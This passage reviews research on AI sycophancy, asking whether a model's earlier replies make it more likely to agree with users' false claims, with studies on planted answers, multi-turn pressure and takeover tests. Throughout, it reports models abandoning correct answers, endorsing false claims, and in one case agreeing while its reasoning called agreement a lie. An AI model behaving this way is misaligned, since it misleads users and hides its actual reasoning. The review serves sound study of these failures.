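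Gemma barely overreacted to advice that agreed with it, which moved its confidence by 1.1 times the ideal amount. A model that only deferred to others should overreact to agreement as well as disagreement, so Kumaran and colleagues propose two separate tendencies. One is an oversensitivity to contradiction, which they think training on human feedback may encourage. The other is an attachment to a visible earlier answer.

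Someone chatting to such a model could easily see it repeat a doubtful answer for as long as nobody objected, then drop a good one at the first objection. The objections in this experiment came from an imaginary AI adviser, though, so a user's objection may have a different effect.

### Labelling an answer as the model's

Kumaran and colleagues mostly showed Gemma its own earlier answers, whereas Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, told models they had given answers that they had not actually given. They used 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether a young adult or a parent of three should get a scarce hospital bed. Each model rated its preference from 1 (strongly for one option) to 7 (strongly for the other).

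Wang and Koch then asked the question again and added a line that gave a different number as the previous answer. The model had originally given this number some probability, but not the highest. The line attributed the answer to the model, to the user or to another AI assistant. Wang and Koch counted the model as adopting the planted answer if it now gave that number a higher probability than its original top answer. The table shows how often this happened.

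| Model | "Your previous answer" | "The user's previous answer" | "Another AI assistant's previous answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

GPT-4o was over five times as likely to adopt a position when the prompt attributed it to GPT-4o as when the prompt attributed it to another AI. For GPT-5.4, the gap was only 5 points. No model adopted positions attributed to the user more often than those attributed to itself. Wang and Koch describe the weaker effect as a feature of newer models, but age doesn't fully explain it, because DeepSeek-V3.2 came out later than Phi-4.

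The newer models responded much less to a claim about their past than to an instruction. In a version where the added line only told the model to consider the planted position and evaluate it carefully, GPT-5.4 adopted the position in 85% of cases, compared with 12% when the same experiment presented it as GPT-5.4's previous answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 54% and 19%. The low figures therefore don't mean that these models held firmly to their views.

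Wang and Koch tested "Note that" and "your" separately on 20 of the dilemmas to find out which words mattered. Across four models combined, removing "your" clearly reduced adoption, while removing only "Note that" made no significant difference. But two of the models produced most of this result. Qwen-3.7-Max adopted the position in 36% of cases with "your" alone and 10% with neither phrase. GPT-4o needed both phrases for the full effect, adopting the position in 81% of cases with both (based on only 31 trials), 24% with "your" alone and 13% with "Note that" alone. Neither phrase made much difference to GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini.

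Wang and Koch also tested whether the models would keep an adopted position after a counterargument. They presented the dilemma again, repeated the line about the previous answer and added an argument for the model's original favourite. Five of the models kept between 26% and 31% of their adopted positions, Phi-4 kept 42%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 47% and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%.

They interpret this as the model defending a position because it had committed to it a round earlier. Their method does not support that reading very well, because the counterargument came in a separate request that left out the reply in which the model had adopted the position. The model saw only the planted line again and an argument against it, with no record of its earlier commitment. The result therefore shows that the line can outweigh an argument in cases where it has already worked once. Ownership also made no difference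 at this stage for GPT-4o, which kept about 24% of the positions regardless of whose they were supposed to be.

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so adopting the planted position isn't necessarily a mistake. The model has little evidence that the prompt misreports its earlier reply, and if it really had chosen 3, that choice would be some evidence of its values. Questions with right answers make a clearer test.

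In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) used 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They first ordered each model to argue for a wrong option. In a new session, the model answered the question normally, and if it was right, they showed it the argument for the wrong option. Half the time the argument was anonymous, and the rest of the time they told the model that it had produced the argument in an earlier session when asked the same question.

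The note made all seven models more likely to abandon their correct answer, raising the average rate from 48.7% to 55.7%. The increase was 18.7 points for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, 7 points for GPT-5.1 (from 23.4% to 30.4%) and about 1 point for Gemma 4. All the models had thinking turned off.

The model did write the argument, but the note did not mention that researchers had ordered it to defend a wrong answer. A model that usually gets MMLU questions right has some reason to take its own honest reasoning seriously, so part of the increase may be a sensible response to a misleading note. The experiment also shows that a model's attachment to its own answers does not always favour the first one, since the label helped to overturn a correct first answer.

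### The model's earlier reply against the user's opinion

An agreement error begins with the user, so it matters whether a model's own past reply influences it more than the user's opinion does. Nam and colleagues compared the two on 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor employees with tracking systems. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer yes or no to each claim 50 times and noted each model's usual answer to each claim. They then added the opposite view to the conversation, either as the assistant's earlier reply or as the user's opinion.

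The models departed from their usual answer in less than 5% of responses when neither the user nor a planted assistant reply gave the opposite view, in 18% when the user held it, and in 28% when Nam and colleagues had planted it as the assistant's reply. The 18% is ordinary sycophancy, and the planted reply had a larger effect even though it contradicted what the model normally said.

The order was different for questions with right answers. In Nam and colleagues' programming and geometry tests, several planted replies lowered accuracy by 36% and 37% relative to the starting level, while a single wrong suggestion from the user lowered it by 45% and 39%.

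Consistency may matter more for opinions than for problems with a correct answer, because a model's earlier reply can partly determine what its view on workplace monitoring is, but not the answer to a geometry problem. Wang and Koch's results on dilemmas, where models followed their supposed past answers at least as often as the user's, also fit this explanation, though neither study tested it directly.

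The mountain hut conversation is about boiling water, a question with a right answer, so the geometry and programming results may be the better guide to it. They suggest the cook's false claim could be at least as harmful as the model's agreement with it. Removing the agreement from the history but leaving the claim might therefore solve only part of the problem.

### An essay the model wrote itself

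The answers in these experiments were mostly single letters, numbers or short statements. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, used much longer text that the model had just written. They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or about an unrelated topic in statistics. They then asked it to ignore the essay and give its true view of Putin's leadership, economic effectiveness, vision and impact on Russia, as ratings.

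The essays still strongly affected the ratings. GPT-4o's average rating after a favourable essay was 3.8 standard deviations above its average after a hostile one. People also shift towards a position they have argued for, but much less.

In people, the shift is larger when they believe they chose what to write. Lehr and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 900 conversations. In half of the conversations they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay, and in the other half they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The gap between favourable and hostile essays was 3.2 standard deviations without the supposed choice and 4.2 with it. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated the quality and positivity of the essays, and differences in these ratings did not explain the result.

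Lehr and colleagues accept that a favourable essay might make any later text about Putin more favourable. But they argue that this effect would not depend on choice, and conclude that GPT-4o behaves as though it had something like a human sense of self.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that everything a language model writes depends on its input text, so this dependence can't be a rival explanation. They add that seemingly irrelevant changes to a prompt can have large effects, so changing the wording about choice could matter even if the model has no sense of self. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answer that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics the human pattern, not that it is sentient, and offer new data against their critics' argument.

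Whether or not GPT-4o has a sense of self, the experiment does not separate the effect of having written an essay from the effect of its text. GPT-4o wrote every essay it saw, so there is no comparison with the same essay by somebody else. Lehr and colleagues could have provided one by also pasting some of the essays into the user's message. The effect of choice suggests that the circumstances of writing matter as well as the essay, but the order and the invitation to write were worded differently and stayed in the conversation history, so their wording could also explain the effect.

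The study shows that a model's own writing can shift its later judgements, even when the model wrote it on request and the prompt includes an instruction to disregard it. If the mountain cook asked for a note explaining to companions why water boils hotter at altitude, the note might influence later answers in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

### Planted answers and real replies

The model had not given most of the replies that researchers presented as its own, at least not sincerely, and these may carry less weight than real ones. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged code and actions more leniently when these appeared in their own turn, especially when they had actually produced them. Merely stating who the author was had little effect. If agreement works the same way, experiments with planted answers and labels could underestimate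 the influence of replies the model really gave.

The findings on labels are mixed. A label alone removed Gemma's bias in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment and changed GPT-4o's moral positions, but it did little in Khullar and colleagues' tests. The experiments used different tasks, such as judging finished code and answering a question again. Until someone compares labels and real turns on the same questions, an experiment that uses only labels is weak evidence about ordinary chats.

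Another limitation is that the answers are short, whereas in a real chat the model usually gives reasons for its agreement, which also stay in the history. Nikeghbal and colleagues varied the length of their anonymous wrong arguments from one sentence to ten, and the average share of abandoned answers rose only from 48.4% to 50.2%. But two of the smaller Qwen models abandoned their answers about 10 percentage points more often when the arguments were longest, so the effect of added reasons probably depends on the model.

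### Protecting right answers and entrenching wrong ones

Attachment to an earlier answer is useful when that answer is right. Suppose a question has two options, a share q of first answers are right, and seeing the first answer lowers the rate of switching by s for right and wrong answers alike. Seeing it then saves qs right answers from being dropped and stops (1 − q)s wrong ones from being corrected. The net gain in accuracy is

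qs − (1 − q)s = (2q − 1)s,

which is positive if more than half of the first answers are right.

When advice opposed its first answer, Gemma switched about 46 percentage points less often if it could see that answer. If 75% of first answers were right, this would keep 34 right answers and 11 wrong ones from being changed in every 100 questions, a net gain of 23. If only 40% were right, it would keep 18 right answers and 27 wrong ones, a net loss of 9. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume the same drop in switching for right and wrong answers. Gemma switched more readily when it was less confident, and less confident answers are more often wrong.

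Showing the model its own answer looks worse when nobody challenges that answer. Without advice, Gemma mostly reconsidered the answers it was least sure of when its first answer was hidden, but it reconsidered none of them when the answer was visible.

For the same reason, the model's first reply to a false claim is important. That reply is worth protecting only if it corrects the mountain cook instead of agreeing.

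In an agreement error, the user and the model's earlier reply also support the same claim, whereas most of these experiments put them in conflict or tested one at a time. In the nearest equivalent, Gemma was shown its first answer and the adviser agreed with that answer, and Gemma never changed it. Contradiction had a strong effect on Gemma, so a cook who checked a guidebook and objected would probably get the right answer, but a cook who still believed the claim would have no reason to object.

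## How often models give in, turn by turn

Most studies of sycophancy over several turns don't edit the model's replies. A script or another language model plays a user who presses a point repeatedly, and the researchers record when the model gives in. If each agreement made the next one more likely, agreement errors should build up over the conversation. In some of these studies they do, while in others nearly all the giving in happens right away. Much of the difference comes from how the simulated user behaves and what the researchers count.

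### Turn of flip, number of flips and first-yield rate

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a set of 500 conversations with five model replies each. In some, the model has to defend one side of a debate, and in others the user's question rests on a stereotype or a false claim. GPT-4o judged whether each reply kept to the expected position.

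The benchmark has two measures. The turn of flip is how early the model first departs from the expected position. Its published averages run from 0.7 to nearly 5, so in effect it counts the replies before the first failure. The number of flips is how often the position changes from one reply to the next. If 1 is a reply that holds the position and 0 is one that doesn't, then 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 both have two replies before the first failure, but the first has one flip and the second has three.

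In the debates, the user just said each time that they disagreed and asked for the model's thoughts. The small model Qwen2.5-7B held its position for 0.83 replies on average and changed position 2.63 times out of a possible four. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early thinking model, held its position for 4.97 replies and almost never changed it. Qwen's changes of position suggest that giving in once did not commit it to giving in again, although some of its failures were neutral replies rather than agreement.

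Different patterns of giving in can produce the same average turn of flip. A score of 2.5 could mean that every conversation fails around the middle, or that half fail immediately and half never do. The first-yield rate distinguishes these cases. It is the share of conversations in which the model gives in at the next turn, among those in which it has not yet done so. Hong and colleagues report enough data to calculate this rate for the first push in the debates, where it was 85% for Qwen2.5-7B, 55% for Llama-3.1-8B and zero for Qwen2.5-72B.

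*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) used longer conversations, asking three small models multiple-choice questions and following up as many as seven times. Some follow-ups came from templates, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people choose another answer. In a second version, another model wrote an argument for a wrong option. With templates that criticised the answer, Llama 3.1 8B was right 29% of the time after one follow-up, 6% after three and 5% after seven. The questions had ten options, so by the end the model did worse than random guessing. Under similar criticism, Claude Haiku fell from 77% to 30%.

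Liu and colleagues suggest that models anchor on their earlier replies, so that one mistake constrains the next. They did not test this, and Llama changed its answer in roughly a third of follow-ups, which doesn't look much like anchoring. Each follow-up put new pressure on the model, and the study had no conversations of the same length without that pressure for comparison.

### Three pushes against eight current models

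Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent account of when models yield in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. They tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, on 200 questions with thinking turned off. The user asked each question neutrally, then pushed the same answer three times, more directly each time. For example, the user asked at what temperature water boils at normal pressure, then insisted on 110 °C.

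Each question was tested with 13 versions of the pressure, such as plain repetition, a claim of expertise or an expression of despair. Two AI judges labelled each reply, and the main analysis used only labels they agreed on. In a sample of 120 such labels, at least two of three human annotators agreed with 118.

The main measure is final adoption, or how often the model's fourth reply endorsed the user's answer. Yang and colleagues excluded conversations in which the model gave that answer before any pressure. The overall rate was 13.2%, but it varied widely by type of question. The pooled figure for equations below comes from adding up the results for each model.

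| Type of question | Example of what the user pushed | Final adoption, all models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that one lookup can settle | Water boils at 110 °C | 1.3% | 0.0% and 3.6% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue rules out the pushed answer | The Swede's house is red | 6.4% | 0.0% and 20.0% |
| Simultaneous equations | A solution with every value slightly off | 6.4% | 0.0% and 15.0% |
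| Logic puzzles where ruling it out takes 4 to 16 clues | The Dane owns the dog | 29.7% | 10.5% and 57.8% |
| Quantities nobody knows | An exact number of stars in a galaxy | 8.0% | 0.0% and 35.6% |
| Contested policies | Abortion should be legal in nearly all circumstances | 13.1% | 0.4% and 51.4% |
| Personal choices | A warm bath, not a slow walk | 77.0% | 38.6% and 99.5% |

In a statistical model of these results, removing the type of question reduced explanatory power about 3.5 times as much as removing the identity of the model, and over 50 times as much as removing the kind of pressure. Plain repetition led to adoption in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more than the average for fallacious arguments or emotional remarks. When the user falsely claimed that the model had already agreed earlier in the conversation, the rate was 13.1%, so the claim gave the user no advantage. The model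 could see the real history, unlike in the experiments where researchers attributed an invented past answer to a model that could not check.

Endorsing a warm bath counts as an agreement error because the model did not recommend the bath when asked neutrally. But it is hardly a mistake, since learning what someone would like is a good reason to change a recommendation about their evening.

On the hard puzzles, which are closer to the case people usually worry about, most models gave in because they didn't know the answer. A model adopted the wrong answer 3.5% of the time (11 of 310) on puzzles it reliably solved in its other conversations, and 35.5% of the time (114 of 321) on puzzles it mostly failed.

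Yang and colleagues reran two of the models with maximum reasoning. Adoption on these puzzles fell from 19.2% to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 12.5% to zero for GPT-5.6-Luna, which also solved 98% of the puzzles before any pressure, up from 24%. Claude's figure excludes some of the largest problems, where it ran out of tokens before replying. More reasoning helped much less when there was nothing to verify. GPT-5.6-Luna endorsed the user's personal choice 91.0% of the time without maximum reasoning and 89.6% with it, though Claude's rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%.

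### Why the rate falls after the first push

Of the 2,453 final adoptions, 84.0% first appeared after the first push, 9.3% after the second and 6.6% after the third. There were 18,631 eligible conversations, which gives approximate first-yield rates:

| Push | Lasting adoptions that began here | Conversations still holding out | First-yield rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,060 | 18,631 | 11% |
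| Second | 228 | 16,571 | 1.4% |
| Third | 162 | 16,343 | 1.0% |

It would be easy to conclude that models become firmer after resisting once. But the rate can fall even if no conversation ever changes, because the easy cases give in first and leave the stubborn ones behind. Suppose that in 10% of conversations the model yields to any push with a probability of 90%, and in the rest with a probability of 1%. The first-yield rates are then

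first push: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 9.9%

second push: (0.010 × 0.90 + 0.891 × 0.01) / 0.901 = 2.0%

third push: (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.882 × 0.01) / 0.883 = 1.1%.

This is close to the real pattern, although repeated pushing doesn't change the chance of yielding in any conversation. The falling curve could even hide a growing risk. If the model yielded in the stubborn conversations at rates of 0.5%, 0.75% and 1% over the three pushes, the risk in those conversations would double, but the overall rate would still drop from 9.5% to 1.7% and then 1.1%.

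The personal choices show this kind of sorting in the real data. They made up 9% of the eligible conversations but accounted for more than half of the final adoptions, and about 98% of those began at the first push. Without them, the first-yield rate still falls, but by less, from about 4.6% at the first push to about 1% at each of the other two. The remaining questions are themselves a mixture of easy facts and hard puzzles.

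Self-conditioning could also contribute to the fall. When a model holds out, its correction stays in the conversation history and may make it more likely to hold out again. However, the first-yield rate can't measure the effect of earlier agreement, because it counts only conversations in which the model hasn't agreed yet.

### Concessions that models withdrew

In 2,785 conversations the model endorsed the user's answer after the first or second push, and in 573 of these (21%) it had withdrawn that endorsement by the end. The share ranged from 3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 42% for GPT-5.6-Luna. On questions with a known answer, the model returned to the correct answer in only 23% of withdrawals, and in the rest it gave a third answer or none.

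The choice of measure greatly affects the result for GPT-5.6-Luna. On the hard puzzles, it endorsed the wrong answer at the end of 12.5% of conversations, but at some point in 59.8% of them.

The first-yield rates above leave out these withdrawn concessions, so they are somewhat too low. Even if all of them had begun at the second push, the second-push rate would be about 5%, less than half the first-push rate.

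The model endorsed the user's answer at the end of 79% of the conversations in which it had already done so, compared with 1% of those in which it had held out until the last push. This is weaker evidence of carry-over than it looks, because two other differences could explain the whole gap. The first group contains far more of the warm bath and unsolvable puzzle conversations, and the user in that group was repeating a claim the model had just accepted.

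### Longer conversations with a simulated user

A script can't respond to what the model says. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a user who never concedes and offers a new one-sentence argument for a false claim each turn, for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the claim as generally true in its own voice, and ended the conversation there.

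On 100 questions that rested on a false claim, the four commercial models had collapsed in 25% to 51% of conversations by the fifth reply and in 65% to 97% by the twenty-fifth. These totals can only rise, because a collapsed conversation stays in the count, so the table gives the share of the remaining conversations that collapsed in each stretch of replies. It leaves out questions the model got wrong before any pressure.

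| Model | Replies 2–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |

The first stretch contains four pushes and the others contain five, so the stretches have to be compared by their rate of collapse per push. For GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, this rate held steady at first and then fell. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 15% to about 32%, after which only seven conversations were left. Sorting, in which the conversations most prone to collapse drop out first, can only lower the rate, so something must have made Gemini more likely to collapse as the conversation went on.

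An earlier collapse can't explain this, because each conversation stopped at the first one. Smaller concessions might have played a part, but when Tang and colleagues scored every reply from 0 to 4 for how firmly it held the correct position, a drop in the score did not reliably predict a later collapse. The simulated user may just have found better arguments.

The user's skill mattered. On the same questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by the fifth reply in 20% of conversations when the user followed SYCON Bench's fixed script, and in 50% when the simulated user adapted. Results can also differ widely between studies. Claude Sonnet 5 ended up endorsing false answers to simple facts in 0.5% of Yang and colleagues' conversations, but collapsed by the fifth reply in 42% of the conversations here. The questions here were also less simple, so the simulated user doesn't account for the whole gap.

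The two studies' results also differ on emotional appeals. In the scripted conversations, sentences such as "I feel hopeless about this" had no more effect than plain repetition. In SPINE, the model's position weakened after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 20–26% for other tactics. The simulated user chose when to make these appeals and could fit them to the model's last reply, so the higher figure may reflect good timing.

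In 83% of the collapses by Gemini and DeepSeek on false facts, and in 50% of Claude's, the model's reasoning still contained the correct position when it gave in. In one case, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and planned a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. These collapses look more like deference to the user than a growing belief in the claim. If the reasoning stays in the conversation history, the model may read the right answer alongside its own false agreement at the next turn.

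Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) aimed for more ordinary conversations in *FIGS*. Their simulated user sends five messages that follow a plan but respond to the model. The user might, for example, want help with a complaint that accuses a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. Eight recent models showed sycophancy in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 scenarios designed to provoke it. The rate was 27% for GPT-6 Astra and 49% for Claude Fable 5.1.

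For each failure, an AI judge quoted the sentence that showed it most clearly. Of these sentences, 6% came from the first reply, 17% from the second, 20% from the third, 26% from the fourth and 31% from the fifth. This is nearly the reverse of the scripted results, where most adoptions began at the first push.

The rise may have causes other than earlier agreement making later agreement more likely. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that the clearest failure may come well after the first one. The plan also gives the user more to press with at each turn. An instruction to put accuracy first cut the failure rate for every model, to 3% for GPT-6 Astra, but the remaining failures came just as late, as one would expect if the user's plan sets the timing. The most severe failures came even later, with 99% after the first reply, but some of this is true by definition because the scoring guide reserves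 its top score partly for failures that persist after pushback.

### A false claim before or after the model's answer

In two studies from August 2026, the user makes a false claim once, either while asking the question (single-turn) or after the model has answered (multi-turn). The results seem to conflict.

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on 500 medical questions. The models agreed with the false claim in 2.53% of single-turn trials and 6.99% of multi-turn trials. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five models about images. Multi-turn rates were lower on clock faces, mathematical figures and a test of racial stereotypes, but higher on medical slides. The table shows how often each model's answer moved to the false claim.

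| Study | Model | Claim comes with the question | Claim comes after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| | Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| | Mistral Small 24B | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 4.5% | 14.1% |
| Islam and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| | GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
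| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| | Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| | Grok 4.2 | 36.9% | 10.8% |

The conflict mostly disappears when each model is considered separately. Seven of the ten models gave in more often after they had answered, though the difference was tiny for GPT-5.4 Mini. Grok 4.2's large drop strongly affects the averages in the image study. The two studies also selected questions differently. Islam and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly without pressure. Ping and colleagues applied that rule only to the multi-turn trials. This should have lowered the multi-turn rates by removing the hardest questions, so it can't explain why they were higher. Ping and colleagues also mention an earlier study that found the opposite order with questions from the same medical collection.

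In the multi-turn version, the model can see its own correct answer when the user objects. If the tendency to keep a visible answer were the main influence, as it was when Gemma could see its first choice of latitude, these rates should have been lower throughout. For most of the models, the user's contradiction apparently had a stronger effect. Ping and colleagues found that models reconsidered their earlier answers more often in multi-turn trials, and that reconsidering was associated with giving in.

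Fabricated sources had opposite effects in the two versions. They raised the medical models' rate from 1.99% to 3.08% when the claim came with the question, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when it came after the answer. This may be because the models examined the sources more closely in their reasoning after giving their own answer.

Both studies therefore measure what happens to a correct earlier answer. Neither includes a conversation in which the model had already agreed with something false.

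### The user's claim as a rival cause

Evidence from the internals of small models suggests that the user's claim, which stays in the conversation history, could explain repeated agreement. Chen and colleagues traced a user's opinion to a small set of attention heads. They also tested a second round, in which the user rejected the model's correct first answer and proposed a wrong one, and the model switched.

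Eight of the ten early heads with the largest effect in this second round were also in the top ten when the user stated the opinion in the opening message. Across all the early heads, the effects in the two settings had a correlation of 0.73. When the user only expressed doubt without proposing anything, the overlap fell to four heads and the correlation to 0.27. In the opening-message setting, the model hasn't replied yet, so the shared heads can't be carrying its earlier answer. They most likely carry the user's opinion in both settings.

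The finding makes the user's claim a serious alternative explanation for repeated agreement, but it doesn't rule out self-conditioning. The model's earlier reply in the test was correct, so the test could not measure how much an earlier agreement would have added to the effect of the user's claim.

Turn-by-turn curves measure how models give in under repeated pressure. They can't by themselves show that one agreement caused the next. Testing that requires a conversation history edited to already contain an agreement.

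## Whether one agreement leads to the next

To show that agreeing with one false claim makes a chat model more likely to agree with another, a researcher has to vary whether the model agrees with the first claim while keeping the user's messages the same. A limited search found no study that fully does this. The closest studies either edit the model's replies but measure something other than agreement, or measure agreement without editing the replies.

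### The experiment that would settle it

Suppose the mountain cook makes the false claim about boiling water, asks about the pasta, and then says that the body can store vitamin C for years, which is also false. A researcher keeps these three messages word for word and prepares four versions of the history:

- The model's two earlier replies agree with the cook.
- The two replies correct the cook.
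- The two replies are neutral, and as long as the agreeing ones.
- The history contains only the cook's messages.

The researcher then measures how often the model accepts the vitamin claim, which has nothing to do with boiling water, in each version.

The neutral version is needed to tell whether agreeing makes the model more likely to accept the next false claim or correcting makes it less likely. Suppose the model accepts the vitamin claim 30% of the time after agreeing with the cook and 10% of the time after correcting the cook. If the rate after neutral replies is 10%, agreeing caused the whole increase. If it is 30%, agreeing had no effect, and correcting lowered the rate. The version without replies shows the effect of the cook's messages alone, although a run of unanswered messages is unusual input for a chat model.

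Testing for compounding would take more versions, for example with none, one, two or four agreements among eight earlier replies of equal length. It would be better to edit conversations in which the model really did agree, because planted replies may influence it less. The test would need about 1,100 separate conversations per version to reliably tell a rate of 20% from one of 25%.

Failures that come late in ordinary conversations don't show that one agreement leads to the next. Most of the sycophancy that Pulipaka and colleagues recorded came late, but the rule models broke most often, in 33% of scenarios on average, was against giving up a sound position under pressure. A model can break that rule only if it first held the sound position, so an earlier agreement on the same point can't explain those failures.

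### Replaying the user's messages

Li and colleagues hold the user's side fixed, as this experiment requires. In their conversations, a user reveals a task piece by piece. Replacing every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged" raised the average score over 2,973 conversations only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this average combines large changes in both directions. On tasks marked pass or fail, the neutral replies turned 303 of 595 failures (51%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures.

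Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Of 60 single-reply edits that were each run three times, only 72% gave the same kind of result every time. The direction of the change also depended on the task. Neutral replies raised scores by 0.22 on tasks that involved calling software functions but lowered them by 0.13 on programming tasks, where an earlier reply may contain a draft worth keeping.

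They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. This improved the final result at 32% of the positions they tried, worsened it at 11% and left it unchanged at the rest. The distance between the replaced reply and the end of the conversation made almost no difference, which is some evidence that old replies can matter as much as recent ones. The fact that improvements outnumbered declines is weaker evidence, because the pass-or-fail conversations in this group had all failed already and could not get worse.

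Since the user's messages never changed, these results are good evidence that a model's replies affect what it does later. But they are about success at tasks, and the users weren't pressing false beliefs on the model. The direction of the effect also varied so much between tasks that the results are little help in predicting whether one agreement makes the next more likely.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, review this line of work and conclude that models may rely too heavily on earlier mistakes. Their own study is about misunderstandings. For example, a user asks for a flight that leaves no earlier than 6 p.m., and the assistant records the opposite, so every flight it then suggests is wrong. Their method for finding the faulty step after the user rejects a suggestion did substantially better than asking the model that made the mistake. This study is also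 about completing tasks, so it doesn't fill the gap.

### Takeover tests

In a takeover test, a new model continues a conversation that an older model began, and reads the older model's replies as its own. Anthropic described such tests in a December 2025 post on protecting users' well-being. The tests used real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button.

Some of these conversations involved suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles. When the models took them over, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately in 73% and the older Claude Opus 4.1 in 36%. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm that the models handled from the start, the figures were 78% and 56%. The gap between the two tests was therefore 5 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for Opus 4.1, although the tests used different conversations.

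The results were far worse for sycophancy, where Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% of the conversations it took over. Yet in automated audits, Opus 4.5 and the other models of its generation had scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Evidently, a model can do well in conversations it handles from the start and still rarely correct one that has already gone wrong.

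In 2026, Anthropic used the same method to test Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on conversations about personal guidance in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The company cautions that Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so a sycophantic history makes the test harder. A model that scores low may therefore fail less often in conversations it has handled from the beginning.

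Anthropic's explanation amounts to self-conditioning, but the test doesn't establish it. The history contains the users' messages as well as the old replies, and those users may have been unusually persistent or invested in a particular answer. Anthropic also chose conversations in which an earlier model had failed, which selects for difficult users. The same sorting problem makes errors cluster in ordinary records.

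It would help a great deal if Anthropic added a condition that kept each user's messages but put neutral replies between them. If Opus 4.5 then corrected the user in 15% of conversations instead of 10%, the users' messages would explain nearly all the failures. If it did so in 70%, the old replies would explain most of them. Even then, the test would cover only the claim on which the older model had already given in, not a new one.

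### Two weeks of real conversation

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether ordinary use makes a model more agreeable about something new. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask one. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries.

The researchers then added a new question to the end of each conversation. They drew these questions from ten personal conflicts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had decided they had. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and matched the majority of three human annotators about 82% of the time.

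They compared these replies with replies to the same questions in an empty chat. They also tried a "memory profile", a summary of the student that they had extracted from the conversation using another prompt. The changes in the table are estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies in an empty chat | Change with the real conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
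| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Most of these models agreed more on an unrelated matter when it followed earlier conversation. But three details suggest that the model's own earlier agreement wasn't the main reason.

GPT-4.1 Mini generated all the replies in the histories, so it was the only model tested on its own output, and its rate rose by just 4 points. For the other models, GPT-4.1 Mini's replies were presented as their own.

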